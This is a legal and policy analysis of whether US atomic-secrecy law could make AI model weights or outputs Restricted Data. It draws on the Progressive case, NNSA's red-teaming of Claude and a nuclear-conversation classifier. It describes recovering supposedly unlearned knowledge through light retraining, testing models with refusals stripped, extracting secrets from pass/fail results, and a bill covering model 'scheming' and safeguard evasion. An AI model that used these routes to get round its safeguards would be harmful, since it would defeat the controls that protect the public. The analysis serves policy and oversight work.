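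Warren mostly sided with the government. He said the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, had sworn the same in an affidavit for the government. Warren added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognize the relevant ones and ask the right questions. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, as an example of what a clever outsider could do. The example also supports the defence, since a foreign weapons programme could presumably find someone with Taylor's abilities.

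The decision supports the compilation argument less strongly than its reputation suggests. Warren accepted that Morland's synthesis made a difference, but he also found that the article contained new and important concepts. So he did not have to decide whether the Act would let the government suppress an article in which every fact and connection was already in print.

### "Reason to believe"

To get its injunction, the government had to show that publication would probably break section 2274(b), the lesser of the two offences for communicating Restricted Data. Warren held that "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine. The editors' state of mind, the "reason to believe" that the offence requires, was harder to prove. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, swore that he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country.

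Warren did not accuse Knoll of lying, and he called the magazine's campaign for public debate laudable. He still found that the defendants had "reason to believe" publication would cause injury or give an advantage. So he must have read the phrase as a test of what the facts gave a person grounds to think, whatever the person actually thought. He explained the finding very briefly, citing extensive study of the documents and his conclusion that not all the data was publicly available in the same form. His findings also record the official warnings of March 1 and 2, but he did not say how much weight he gave them.

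He also read the statute as requiring little evidence about who would use the data. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he feared it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Several of his findings are about what the article "could" do for unnamed countries, though the last one states that publication "will" cause irreparable damage by speeding up their work. The statute's wording is "will be utilized", and a stricter judge might have asked which country would use the article and for what.

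A ban on publication also had to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had allowed for such bans in extreme cases, such as reports of troop movements in wartime, but in 1971 it had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the Papers were history and because Congress had passed a specific statute on atomic secrets. He compared Morland's technical passages to troop movements and reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine could be corrected later, while one against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

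Even then, the judge tried to avoid issuing an injunction. On March 26 he adjourned until 2 p.m. so that the parties could consider mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge, who would have ten days to work on the deletions. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction that day. As far as he knew, it was the first such order against a publication in American history.

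### How the case collapsed

The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months. The appeals court refused to speed up the case, and in July the Supreme Court declined to order a faster appeal, saying the magazine had lost any right to one through its own delays. Much of the argument took place in secret. The defendants turned down security clearances, which would have limited what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could not tell their clients what they heard in the closed hearing.

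On August 27 Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, sent an 18-page letter on hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The Energy Department classified it and tried to warn every recipient. When a student newspaper in Berkeley, *The Daily Californian*, seemed about to print the letter, the government got a restraining order on September 15. But officials had not known that a Wisconsin paper, *The Madison Press Connection*, also had a copy, and it published the letter in full the next day.

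The Justice Department abandoned its case on September 17. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1 without ruling on Warren's reasoning, and the article became The Progressive's cover story that November. The government announced a criminal inquiry but agreed in September 1980 not to prosecute anyone. The settlement released about 95 percent of the secret court papers and left the magazine to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

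The government's lawsuit had also helped to confirm the article. To win the injunction, the government set aside its "no comment" policy and filed a public affidavit in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland had correctly described the basic principles in general terms. Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about such disclosures. The Energy Department classified their letter, then declassified it in March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case.

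### SILEX

Silex Systems, a private Australian company, developed the SILEX process, which uses lasers to enrich uranium. In 1996 it licensed the process to USEC, an American enrichment company that the government was then privatizing. In 1999 the United States and Australia signed an agreement allowing cooperation on the technology. Officials therefore knew about the process well before June 2001, when the Energy Department announced that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data.

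The decision did not lead to a court case. Silex wanted to sell enrichment technology in the United States, where any commercial plant would need a federal licence and its operators would have to handle secret material. It accepted the restrictions and continued its work, first with USEC and later with a venture led by General Electric. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed that venture to build a plant.

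The government used the Atomic Energy Act to classify private information before SILEX, which is sometimes described as the only known case. Brueckner's patent application was classified as Restricted Data three decades earlier, and it was not the only one. In 1979 the Department renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and it told the House committee that it sponsored none on private applications without Restricted Data. SILEX is a clear case, and an unusually public one, because the Department announced the classification and said openly that the information was private.

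### How much depended on cooperation

In most of these cases, officials did not have to find the private work. The centrifuge companies asked for help, Brueckner reported his own results, and Silex needed an agreement between two governments. *The Progressive* mailed its manuscript to the Energy Department, which wanted to suppress it. Patent applicants submit their inventions to the Patent Office, which must pass those useful in atomic energy to the Energy Department.

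The people who accepted control also had something to lose. A company that wants to enrich uranium needs a licence, and KMS needed permission to continue work that its chief scientist had begun with government money. Government employees risked their jobs. During the *Progressive* case, the Livermore laboratory began investigating Hugh DeWitt, a staff physicist who had given affidavits to the court, for allegedly mishandling classified information. But the magazine held no permit or contract that officials could threaten to withdraw.

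The government could act against such a publisher only through the courts, with mixed results. It quickly won temporary orders against two publications, but nobody in the Morland and Hansen affair faced charges, and the earlier reported prosecutions under section 2274 had all involved espionage. The Energy Department told Congress in June 1980 that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism" and blamed its defeat on "unfortunate factual developments", meaning publication by someone else. McCloskey asked one of the department's lawyers, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi said this might very well be true, though he denied any deliberate policy of frightening scientists.

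An AI developer that asked the Energy Department to check its model before releasing the weights would be doing roughly what *The Progressive* did, and a court could probably stop the release for a while. A developer that released the weights without warning would be closer to *The Madison Press Connection*. Large AI companies are easier to pressure than a small newspaper because many sell to federal agencies and would not want to lose that business. A small group or a foreign developer may have no federal business to lose. Department witnesses told the House subcommittee in 1980 that the law did not forbid merely possessing Restricted Data.

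## Could the weights of a model with nuclear knowledge be Restricted Data?

The easiest case is a model that a weapons laboratory trains on its own secret files. The government owns the files, officials have already marked them as Restricted Data, and the people who handle the model have agreed to follow the secrecy rules, so nobody has to settle how the Atomic Energy Act applies to private ideas.

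### Models inside the weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, wants models with nuclear knowledge. Si Hammond, who runs an advanced computing programme there, says in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* that the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets". NNSA has asked AI companies, universities and others for advice on developing classified AI and preparing its training data. In June 2026 the agency announced the first cloud service approved to process secret Restricted Data across its sites, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The service will support the agency's part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. One Genesis project will search the Department's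 archives, including results from classified experiments and weapons tests, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

In 2025 the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories built a prototype model called Chandler using federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then averages the three sets of updated weights and sends the result back for another round, so the weights travel between sites but the data does not. Sandia Lab News describes the data as hard to share but does not call the prototype's data classified. The laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding to allow the exchange, which suggests that they did not consider the weights harmless. Sharing weights instead of data protects the data only if the data cannot be recovered from them. The researchers are still trying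 to ensure that the model will not "memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it".

That goal makes sense to an engineer, but it would not help much with secrecy law, because a physicist who explains a secret report in her own words discloses Restricted Data just as one who photocopies it does.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy signed by the Energy Secretary, bases its controls mainly on the data. Staff must obey the markings on any data they use to train a model, restrict access to the model according to how sensitive that data is, and treat any controlled data that appears in an answer as a data spill. The policy does not classify the weights separately. It excludes research uses and models that form part of a national security system, so other rules probably govern the most sensitive models.

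Those other rules point fairly clearly to secrecy. The Department's classification rule in the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information. Holders of new material that may contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might need until someone has reviewed it. A careful laboratory would therefore guard weights trained on secret reports as closely as the reports themselves.

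Training can also mix secrets that the Department of Energy tries to keep apart. Its *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) describes need-to-know categories called Sigmas, which limit who may see certain weapon data. If a laboratory trained one model on files from several Sigmas, a scientist with access to only one Sigma might get data from the others by asking the model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, has raised a similar concern about Pentagon plans to train models on classified data. He was less worried about the data reaching the public than about it reaching Pentagon staff who lack the right clearance.

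A commercial model does not become Restricted Data just by moving to a classified computer. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox article reporting that in 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network. The guards were presumably protecting a trade secret. Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so if scientists asked o3 about warheads, only the record of the conversation would become secret. If the laboratory trained its copy further on weapon reports, that copy would need protection, but the copies on OpenAI's servers would be unaffected.

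### A commercial model trained on public text

A company that trains a model on the open internet has no marked files and perhaps no government contract, so the government would have to rely on the born-secret reading of the Act. Zhang and Henderson first apply that reading to the model's answers. They argue that an answer explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, and they see a "high chance" of liability even if the model put the answer together from public sources. They also think the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

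They are more tentative about weights. They suggest that an open-weight model might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information that training embedded in its weights. The secrecy would begin when the information entered the model, and might apply only to the weights responsible for it. With a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would be secret, because the company can filter what users receive. They think the Act may already forbid the release of some capable models, because they consider safeguards added after training "fairly porous".

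The Act's definition does not distinguish between open and closed release, although the distinction is sensible for policy. Data is Restricted Data because of its subject, whether or not anyone can access it. A filter of the kind Zhang and Henderson have in mind can run as a separate program, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights contain Restricted Data after the company publishes them, they already contained it when they were on the company's server. The difference between open and closed release matters for a separate part of the law, the offence of communicating Restricted Data.

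### Data, or something that incorporates data

The government could call the numbers in a weights file "data concerning" weapon design, or it could use the wording of the main offence and call the file an object "involving or incorporating" such data.

The argument that the weights themselves are data is the weaker one. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". A single weight is a number such as 0.0137, which is not a fact about weapons or anything else, so the file of weights looks much more like a medium than like information.

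The government would do better to argue that the file incorporates the data. An encrypted report is also unreadable until someone runs the right program on it, and a court would hardly excuse a defendant who published a secret one along with its key. The comparison is imperfect because decryption recovers a fixed text that somebody wrote, while a model can generate many new texts. The Department's phrase "contains or reveals" would cover a model that outputs secrets when prompted, but a regulation cannot expand a crime that Congress has defined. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the file fits the statute's wording. The word "involving" is probably broad enough to cover it, although a court may be reluctant to base a ten-year sentence on so broad a word.

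The U.S. Code's list of objects includes "model", but its match with the term "AI model" is a coincidence. The government should not expect the word to help it much, since the words around it include "sketch", "plan" and "instrument". A computer file fits more naturally under "information".

Zhang and Henderson's idea that only some of the weights might be secret would be very hard to apply. Training spreads what a model learns over many numbers, and each number helps to produce answers on many subjects. Classification reviewers already deal with secrets that are spread out in this way. Under the Department's rule, a few unclassified facts may form a classified statement when combined, and the reviewer can then mark the passages that combine them. When the secret lies in the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection, the reviewer marks only the collection as a whole. A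 weights file seems closer to the large collection. If so, the whole file would be secret, including everything that makes the model good at unrelated subjects such as French or bookkeeping.

### Who communicates, and when

If a model's weights incorporate Restricted Data, uploading them to a public website fits the offence fairly easily. Publishing counts as communicating, as the judge in the *Progressive* case held. The section also covers attempts, so the government could prosecute before anyone downloads the file, and it does not require recipients to understand what they receive.

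Closed models raise a harder question about the company's state of mind. When a user asks about a weapon and the model replies with a secret, the company's computer sends the text, but probably no employee sees it. A court would probably still treat the answer as the company's communication, much as it would treat an automatic email, because the company controls the system. But the company may learn what the model wrote only when somebody checks the logs, if it learns at all. The user commits no offence by receiving the answer unless she meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

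One provision in the Department's rule requires anyone who generates or possesses matter that potentially contains Restricted Data to have the Department review it before releasing it publicly. Read literally, this provision would make every developer ask the Department before releasing weights. But in the preamble to the 2018 rule, the Department certified that the burden on small businesses would be light because the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data was "very small". The preamble mentions holders of access permits and companies that work on isotope separation, so officials were evidently not thinking of everyone who might train a model on physics papers. The general penalties for ignoring the review are administrative, such as suspension or dismissal, which would not affect someone the government does not employ.

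### What the developer must know or intend

Few developers release a model intending to injure the United States, so the lesser offence, with its "reason to believe" test, is the more likely charge. That test concerns the use of "such data", meaning the Restricted Data, so the government would need to show that the developer had reason to expect somebody to extract the nuclear information and use it. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download can't easily deny that foreigners will have them, but most people who download a model want help with code or translation.

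The developer may not be able to tell that its model contains Restricted Data, because without access to the classification guides it can't distinguish a real secret from a plausible mistake. This ignorance is a fairly good defence until officials test the model and tell the company what they found. After that, an open release would be much harder to defend. A developer who thinks only about legal risk might therefore prefer not to ask officials to test the model.

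Companies that sell to the government may also face the offence written for insiders. Section 2277 of the U.S. Code covers contractors of any federal agency and requires no expectation of harm. On a literal reading, that includes a company that sells a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture. The fine is too small to matter to a large AI company, but an injunction might. To get one under this section, the government would not have to show who might use the data or for what.

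There are good arguments against this reading. Congress was probably thinking of people who learn secrets through their government work, and a court might limit the section to them. The section also refers to "Restricted Data" without the phrase "involving or incorporating", so a company could argue that a weights file is only a medium for Restricted Data and falls outside the section.

Zhang and Henderson look for evidence of a developer's state of mind in its public warnings. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that about a year earlier it had warned that models might pose "real risks" within two to three years by helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added that it now believed those risks were substantially closer. In the *Progressive* case, the judge largely inferred the editors' reason to believe from the article's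 content. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had announced the danger itself.

A general warning is weak evidence for this offence. Anthropic was writing about what advanced models as a group might do, and nuclear weapons were one item among several. The statute concerns particular data that "will" be used. A test report on the model in question would be much stronger evidence. If a company recorded that its model gave accurate and unusual help with weapon design and then uploaded the weights, it would have trouble claiming surprise. If the company kept the model closed, the same report might help it by showing that it had found the problem and added filters. Courts would also have a practical reason not to rely on published warnings, since companies could avoid the legal risk by no longer publishing them.

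### Public sources, guesses and textbooks

A developer's most obvious defence is that the model learned only from public text. This defence works for information that the government has declassified. The Department's rule also presumes that basic science and most information on civilian power reactors are unclassified, so a model could teach physics very well without containing any Restricted Data.

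Information can still be classified after it becomes public, though, because under the same rule an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify it. Officials will consider declassification if the disclosure is authoritative enough. But before classifying new information, the Department's classification director must consider whether it is so widely known that secrecy would make the whole system less credible, and the director can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. A developer whose model repeats what is in every university library should win on these tests. The case is much less clear if the model connects facts from a dozen obscure papers in a way that nobody had published.

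The developer could also argue that the model infers information rather than storing it. This is partly a question of fact, and research on memorization suggests that models do both. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) measured how likely various models were to continue a passage with the book's exact next words. Even the largest models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book and of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That model's weights can accurately be described as "incorporating" those two texts. Real weapon secrets presumably appear much less often in public text than Harry Potter does, so a model that states one may well have inferred it.

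On the born-secret reading, an answer the model infers is Restricted Data once it exists, just as a physicist's new idea is. That does not mean the weights incorporated the answer beforehand, any more than a calculator contains every sum it can do. The sensible test is how much the user has to add. If the model reliably gives the secret when asked a plain question, it seems fair to say that the weights incorporate it, even if no document in the training data stated it. If an expert has to guide the model through a long calculation and discard its errors, the expert has done much of the inventing. Zhang and Henderson recognize the problem by listing weights with information embedded in them separately from AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research.

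Models also make mistakes, and it's not obvious that a wrong answer is "data" about weapon design. The definition does not require accuracy. But the Department is supposed to classify only information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and a design that would not work might only waste an enemy's time. An answer that mixes one true secret with several errors is more troublesome, and its value depends on whether the reader can tell which part is true. One reason for the government's "no comment" policy is to avoid helping readers do that.

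Perhaps the best argument against covering weights is that the same reading would also catch textbooks and search engines. Most textbooks are safe because their contents are unclassified, but search engines are less so. If a secret document leaks and a search company copies it into its index, the index literally incorporates Restricted Data. The company is protected because it has no reason to believe anyone will use that document to cause harm, and because no official has shown an interest in suing it. So the literal reading already covers a good deal that nobody wants to punish. A court might respond by reading the Act narrowly for everyone. Or it might find that models are different because, unlike a search engine, a model can answer questions that no existing page answers.

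### Taking the knowledge out

A developer could try to avoid the problem by removing nuclear text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about those threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

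Removing knowledge after training has been much less reliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models from which such methods had supposedly removed certain facts and trained them a little more. The models regained 88 percent of the accuracy they had before the removal, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. If the legal test is whether the public can retrieve information from the weights, methods like these probably do not change the weights' legal status.

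Filtering the training data is the better legal defence, but a company can't filter for Restricted Data without knowing what is on the secret list. It would have to remove whole subjects, including physics that the government considers unclassified. Even then, it would have little protection against a strong model rebuilding some of the missing material from the science that remains.

### Twelve answers in a thousand

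Suppose a company, Alder, trains a model on public text. Before release, cleared reviewers ask it 1,000 questions about nuclear weapons and find Restricted Data in 12 answers. Seven repeat published claims that the government never declassified. Three combine unclassified facts into a classified statement. The last two contain points that the reviewers cannot find in any public source.

On the government's reading, all 12 answers are Restricted Data. To decide whether the weights incorporate any of it, the reviewers ask each of the 12 questions 50 more times. The model repeats the seven printed claims nearly every time and the three combinations about half the time, but it never repeats either of the unpublished points. Those two look like lucky guesses, and a user who saw one among 50 different answers would have no reason to pick it. So the best evidence that the weights incorporate Restricted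 Data comes from the claims already in print, where another disclosure probably does the least harm. The government's strongest case would be the three combinations, which the model produces fairly reliably and which may be new to the user.

At a rate of 1.2 percent, if users asked a closed model 100,000 questions like the reviewers', about 1,200 answers would contain Restricted Data. A filter that caught 99 percent of those answers would let 12 through, and Alder could improve the filter when it found them. The rate hardly matters for an open release, because users can ask as often as they like and Alder can't make them keep a filter.

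Alder's legal position also depends on how much of this the Act covers. Where the table mentions an offence, it assumes that the government can prove the required state of mind.

| The Act covers | Alder publishes the weights | Alder keeps the weights and sells access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The upload is an offence, and a court could stop it in advance. Once the file is out, strangers hold copies of a secret. | Alder may keep the file, but could commit an offence by giving a copy to a cloud provider or customer. Secret answers are also a problem. |
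| Only the outputs | The upload is lawful under the Act. A user who gets a secret answer may commit an offence by passing it on. | Alder communicates Restricted Data whenever a secret answer reaches a user, so it depends on filters. |
| Neither | The Act does not restrict the upload. The government would need another law, such as export controls. | The Act restricts neither the file nor the answers. |

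A court could hardly exclude the outputs without rejecting the born-secret reading for private information altogether. If a physicist's own idea is Restricted Data, the same idea is still Restricted Data when a machine writes it down. A court that accepted the reading might apply it only to the outputs, to avoid declaring the weights, a general-purpose file, secret because of a few answers. But then the Act would restrain the closed model, which Alder can still correct, and not the release of the weights, which is irreversible. Constitutional law may favor the opposite result, since Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create but not the weights.

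If the government classified Alder's weights, the Department would have to follow its written determination with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice would not have to give any details. It would do little harm if it were published before the weights were released. If thousands of people had already downloaded the file, a notice that identified it would tell foreign weapons programmes that the model was worth questioning. Officials might reasonably decide to say nothing, even if they were sure the law allowed them to classify the weights.

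### Does the Act override state rules?

Zhang and Henderson also conclude from the Act's possible reach that states may have no power to regulate nuclear information risks from AI. Under the doctrine of field pre-emption, federal law displaces all state law on a subject that Congress meant to regulate alone. Their main example is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. They argue that federal authority over the subject might be exclusive because the Act already regulates similar harms and has no savings clause (a provision that preserves state law).

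The point about the savings clause is overstated. Section 274 of the Act, which lets states take over some regulation of nuclear materials, preserves their authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. That clause applies only to its own section and does not mention information, so it doesn't protect a law like SB 1047 from preemption. But the Supreme Court has left states more room than exclusive federal control would allow. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), it held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, but it let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker.

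*Silkwood* helps a state that wants to make developers pay for harm, as SB 1047 would have done. But neither case was about secrecy, where the federal interest is stronger. A state plainly can't declassify Restricted Data or authorize anyone to receive it. If a state required Alder to publish its nuclear test results in full, the company might have to break federal law to comply, and federal law would prevail even if Congress had not occupied the whole field. A state rule requiring Alder to secure its weights would create no such conflict. Whatever a court decided about nuclear information, the Atomic Energy Act would give it no reason to strike down a state's rules on models that help people make chemical or biological weapons.

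## Who can tell whether a model can produce Restricted Data?

Alder's reviewers could sort 1,000 answers because they had clearances and classification guides. Alder's own staff had neither, so they might have spotted the answers that sounded expert but couldn't have told which were secret. Zhang and Henderson ask how the creators of a model can know about such risks. For nuclear secrets, a developer more or less has to ask the government, which can't answer freely.

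### Why the test is secret too

Officials have to run any serious test on a classified computer, so the company has to let the model's weights leave its own machines. If officials used the company's website instead, its servers would record every question. A well-aimed question about a secret point suggests that the point matters, and several hundred would show a reader roughly where the secrets are.

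A cleared reviewer then compares the answers with the guides. If an answer contains Restricted Data, the record of it is secret, and so is the reviewer's judgment that it is correct. If the reviewer sent the marked answers back to Alder, its engineers would learn which of the model's many guesses about weapon design were right.

Officials can avoid this by telling the developer only whether the model passed or failed. A developer whose model fails then knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Even pass-or-fail results can reveal information if the developer gets enough of them. Suppose that one of 1,000 sample answers contains a secret. The developer submits half of them, learns whether that half fails, splits the failing half in two and repeats. Ten results are enough to find the answer that contains the secret. To prevent this, an agency would have to limit the number of attempts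 as well as the detail in each result, which would make it hard to repair a model by trial and error.

Having a few employees with clearances helps the company somewhat. They could read the full results and ask for a stricter filter, but they couldn't explain why to the uncleared engineers who had to build it. The lawyers for *The Progressive* were in much the same position with their clients.

Refusals complicate the test further, because a model that declines to answer may still have the answer in its weights. Testers therefore want a version without the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company used such a version for parts of its chemical and biological testing because refusals had lowered the scores.

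### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading commercial model in a top secret environment. NNSA's staff red-teamed the model, trying to make it help someone misuse nuclear technology. The pilot went on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025. In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings.

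Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could do their own testing. The secrecy is understandable, because if Anthropic had announced that Claude 3 Sonnet could explain weapon secrets, people would have asked it for them. But the public can't tell from the secrecy whether the findings were good or bad.

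NNSA also may not have been looking mainly for Restricted Data. The agency wanted to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which is a different question. A model might give a lot of help using only declassified physics, or output a secret that is of little use to anyone.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and they built the classifier from it. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

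NNSA and Anthropic then had to check the classifier, but NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. There were more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

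In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2 percent benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

These figures are weaker evidence about false alarms than they appear. They are consistent with each other only if about 73 percent of the test conversations, or roughly 220 of 300, were harmful, which leaves about 80 benign ones. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero false alarms in 80 benign conversations is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent.

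Harmful conversations are much rarer among real users than in the test set. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 are harmful. The classifier would catch about 19 of those. If it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations, someone would have to find the 19 among about 1,000 false alarms.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming questions and didn't know it was running. Catching them is encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement contains no detection or false-alarm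 rate for real traffic.

The classifier also does not detect Restricted Data itself. NNSA made its list suitable for uncleared staff, so the list presumably describes signs of a dangerous conversation and leaves out the secret facts. The classifier might therefore miss a secret contained in the answer to a student's innocent question, or flag a would-be bomb maker who had received only nonsense. This design is sensible for preventing misuse, but a company accused of communicating Restricted Data could not use it to prove that no secret had reached a user.

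### What developers publish

Leading developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Some older cards discussed tests of nuclear knowledge in detail. For its o1 model, OpenAI recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear subjects, many with government or industry experience, to question a version that it had not trained to refuse. It also tested the model on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and related topics, on which the finished o1 beat the earlier GPT-4o by 20 percent. OpenAI added 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge and calculation. Tests like these can show that a model is getting better at nuclear engineering, but not whether it has worked out a secret, unless whoever marks the answers knows the secret and is free to say so.

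Nuclear weapons are much less prominent in the 2026 system cards. The introduction to OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and their ability to improve AI. In its summary of the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI (2026) highlights cybersecurity first, where Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. Anthropic's September card has headings for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy but none for nuclear weapons.

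The biology results in that card show what outsiders lack on the nuclear side. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where it considers anything above 0.80 notable. It also prints the scale its experts used to rate the model's help and discloses that one chemistry expert gave the model a zero. A reader can use these numbers to dispute Anthropic's conclusions.

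Someone may still be testing the newest models for nuclear knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic said that its work with NNSA was continuing, and a classified test might not appear in a system card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, records evaluations at one company that covered nuclear and radiological capabilities along with biological and chemical ones. But developers often combine the four under the abbreviation CBRN, and readers can learn little about any one of them from a single CBRN rating. Companies may also give nuclear weapons a lower priority because a would-be bomb maker would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, even with a model's help.

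### When anyone can download the weights

The Anthropic classifier works because Anthropic runs it. Much can depend on who runs the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards against biological and cyber misuse and relaxes some of them in Mythos for customers it has vetted. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers could still run a nuclear classifier on its own servers, but someone with a private copy would have no reason to install one.

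NNSA's red teaming is more useful for open-weight models if it happens before release. The testers would have to evaluate the weights without the filters of a finished product. They would also have to retrain the model a little to see whether any knowledge the developer tried to remove comes back.

Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect. NNSA can download one, copy it to a classified computer and ask it anything without the developer seeing the questions. This works as well for Chinese models as for American ones. However, by the time NNSA can download a model this way, anyone else can too.

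### The ATOMIC Act

Anthropic describes its work with NNSA as voluntary, and a developer that would rather not know what its model can do has some legal reason to decline such testing. Two bills in Congress would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory for large developers. The newer one is the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965). Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on July 27 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

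The bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program that used experts from the national laboratories. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the experts would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. The program would also develop technical standards and plans for containing problems. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The Department would report to Congress within a year, say whether more legislation was needed, and update the report annually. The program would last seven years.

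Deseret News lists five kinds of event that the bill defines as an "AI nuclear incident":

- generating technical help that is likely to serve someone who wants to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully
- generating Restricted Data
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or foreign terrorist organization gaining access to such a system or interfering with it
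- "scheming behavior" that relates to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

As Deseret News reports it, the second item doesn't require that the user meant harm or that the answer was useful. All 12 of Alder's secret answers would count, including the seven that repeated claims already in print. Alder couldn't identify any of these incidents by itself, so the government's cleared testers would have to count them. The item also concerns what a model generates, so it wouldn't settle whether the weights themselves are Restricted Data.

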